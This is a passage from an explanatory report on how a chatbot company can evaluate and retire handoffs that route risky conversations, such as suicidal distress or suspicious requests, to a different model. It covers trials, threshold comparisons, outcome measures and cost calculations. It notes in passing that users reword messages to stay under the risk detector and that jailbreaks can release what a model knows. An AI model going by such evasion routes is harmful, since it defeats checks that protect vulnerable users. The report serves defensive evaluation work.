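conversations, which comes to roughly 470,000. If the outcome is instead a harmful answer, and the handoff reduces its rate from 10% to 5%, about 430 per group are enough. A company can therefore test answers quickly, but testing for deaths or injuries would take a very large product and some way of learning what happened to its users.

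The outpatient trial solved this second problem with medical and death records. Its protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, automatically assigned everyone identified as at risk to a group, and all groups kept access to their normal care. A chatbot company usually has no such records, and linking chats to them without the user's consent would be a serious intrusion.

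Some people shouldn't be in a trial. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, asked visitors to a Dutch helpline's website for consent, and sent those who were already likely to make contact to the helpline's details. A chat company should likewise never assign someone in a clear crisis to the model it believes is worse. Both trial groups should get crisis information, and independent experts should be able to stop the trial. A consent form could drive a distressed user away, so the company could ask all users for permission in advance.

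When handoffs are used for containment, randomising which conversations are handed off would mean deliberately giving some suspicious requests to the most capable model. The company should instead hire testers to attack the system with and without the handoff.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

A company that won't randomise can compare conversations that scored just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except for the handoff, so the handoff probably caused any jump in outcomes at the threshold. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

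*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) illustrates the method with a study of 156,028 emergency patients. Those with a blood test result above a cutoff were much more likely to get a scan with contrast dye, which doctors feared might damage the kidneys. Patients above the cutoff were on average about ten years older than those below it, but the age gap was much smaller close to the cutoff. Crossing the cutoff made almost no difference to later kidney function. This result applies only to patients near the cutoff, and a chat company's test of handoffs would likewise apply only to borderline conversations.

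If some users switch back to the primary model, the company has to adjust the estimate. Suppose crossing the threshold raises the share of users who talk to the receiving model by 80 percentage points and lowers the share with a bad outcome by 2 points. Among users whose model changed because of the threshold, the reduction in bad outcomes is then 2/0.8, or 2.5 points, provided crossing the threshold affects outcomes only by changing which model users talk to.

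Users who reword their messages to stay just below the threshold can bias the comparison, because the two groups then differ before any handoff. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend checking whether unusually many scores fall just on one side of the threshold, and whether users' characteristics from before the handoff also change abruptly there.

Repeated scoring creates a subtler problem if a company summarises each conversation by its highest risk score, because a handoff changes what the user writes next and therefore the later scores. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) gives an example from hospital alerts in which a true four-point reduction in risk looks like a one-point increase. The usual check for unevenly distributed scores doesn't reveal the error in this example, because the alert raises some later scores and lowers others. Using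 each patient's first score and adjusting for those alerted later gives the right answer if early and late alerts work equally well. The same approach should suit handoffs, though an early handoff may well help more than a late one.

### What to count

No single measure covers both the harm a handoff prevents and the harm it does, so a company needs several.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
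|---|---|---|
| Harm in the answers | Experts grade them without knowing the model | A good answer may not help the user |
| Unneeded refusals | Refused or evaded requests that were harmless | Misses answers that help but also lecture |
| Abandoned conversations | Users who leave soon after the switch | Some leave because they feel better |
| Help sought | Use of a helpline link, or a later question to the user | A click isn't a conversation with a counsellor |
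| Later return | Whether users come back, and in what state | Can reflect trust or dependence |

Van der Burgt and colleagues' trial shows how these measures can give different results. They randomised 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who were reluctant to contact the helpline to get either a message tailored to their reason for not calling or general advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the general-advice group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored group nevertheless rated themselves more likely to make contact later, so a company that asked only about intentions would have judged the message a success.

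In the same trial, 36.8% of participants closed the page before the end: 241 of the 610 in the tailored group and 209 of the 612 in the other. That gap could also be due to chance, but it is larger than the difference in link use. A handoff that gave better answers but caused a few more users to leave could easily do no good overall.

No AI provider appears to have published outcomes for users after a handoff. OpenAI and Anthropic have published scores for their models' answers and some figures on how often their safeguards intervene. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

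From 1 July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* adds that the state must post data from these reports online. The counts won't show whether anyone got help. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the detector raises many false alarms.

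### When to repeat the test and when to retire the handoff

A company should repeat the replay test whenever it changes the primary model, the receiving model, the detector or the standing instructions. The test takes few enough resources to run before each release. A new live trial makes sense when replay shows a large change, or when the product reaches new groups of users. Between releases, the company should repeat the silent measurements every few months, because users change how they write.

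A company should retire the handoff when it no longer does better than the best single model, chosen in advance. In the earlier example of a detector for suicidal thoughts, 4.5% of flags were right. If every switch does 1 unit of harm and an unneeded one does 1 more, handing off every flagged conversation reduces harm only if each correct handoff prevents more than about 43 units. Suppose again that a bad answer does 300 units of harm. The receiving model then has to give 14 or 15 fewer bad answers than the primary model in every 100 risky conversations. The gap between OpenAI's two versions of GPT-5 on suicide and self-harm was about 14 in 100, so with this detector the handoff would prevent roughly as much harm as it caused. If the next primary model halved the gap, the company should raise the detector's threshold substantially or retire the handoff.

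A trial that finds no significant difference isn't enough reason to retire a handoff, since the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. The company should look at the largest benefit consistent with the data and retire the handoff if even that doesn't outweigh the unnecessary switches. It should decide this separately for each kind of risk. OpenAI withdrew its distress routing from free users without publishing such a comparison.

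When a handoff is used for containment, better behavior from the primary model isn't enough reason to retire the handoff, because a jailbreak could still release what the model knows. The handoff is no longer useful once the primary model can't help an attacker more than the receiving model can, or once attackers can easily get equally capable help elsewhere.

The company can phase out a handoff by first turning it off for a random share of borderline conversations while the detector keeps running. If the answers in that group get worse, the company can turn the handoff back on before the change affects most users.
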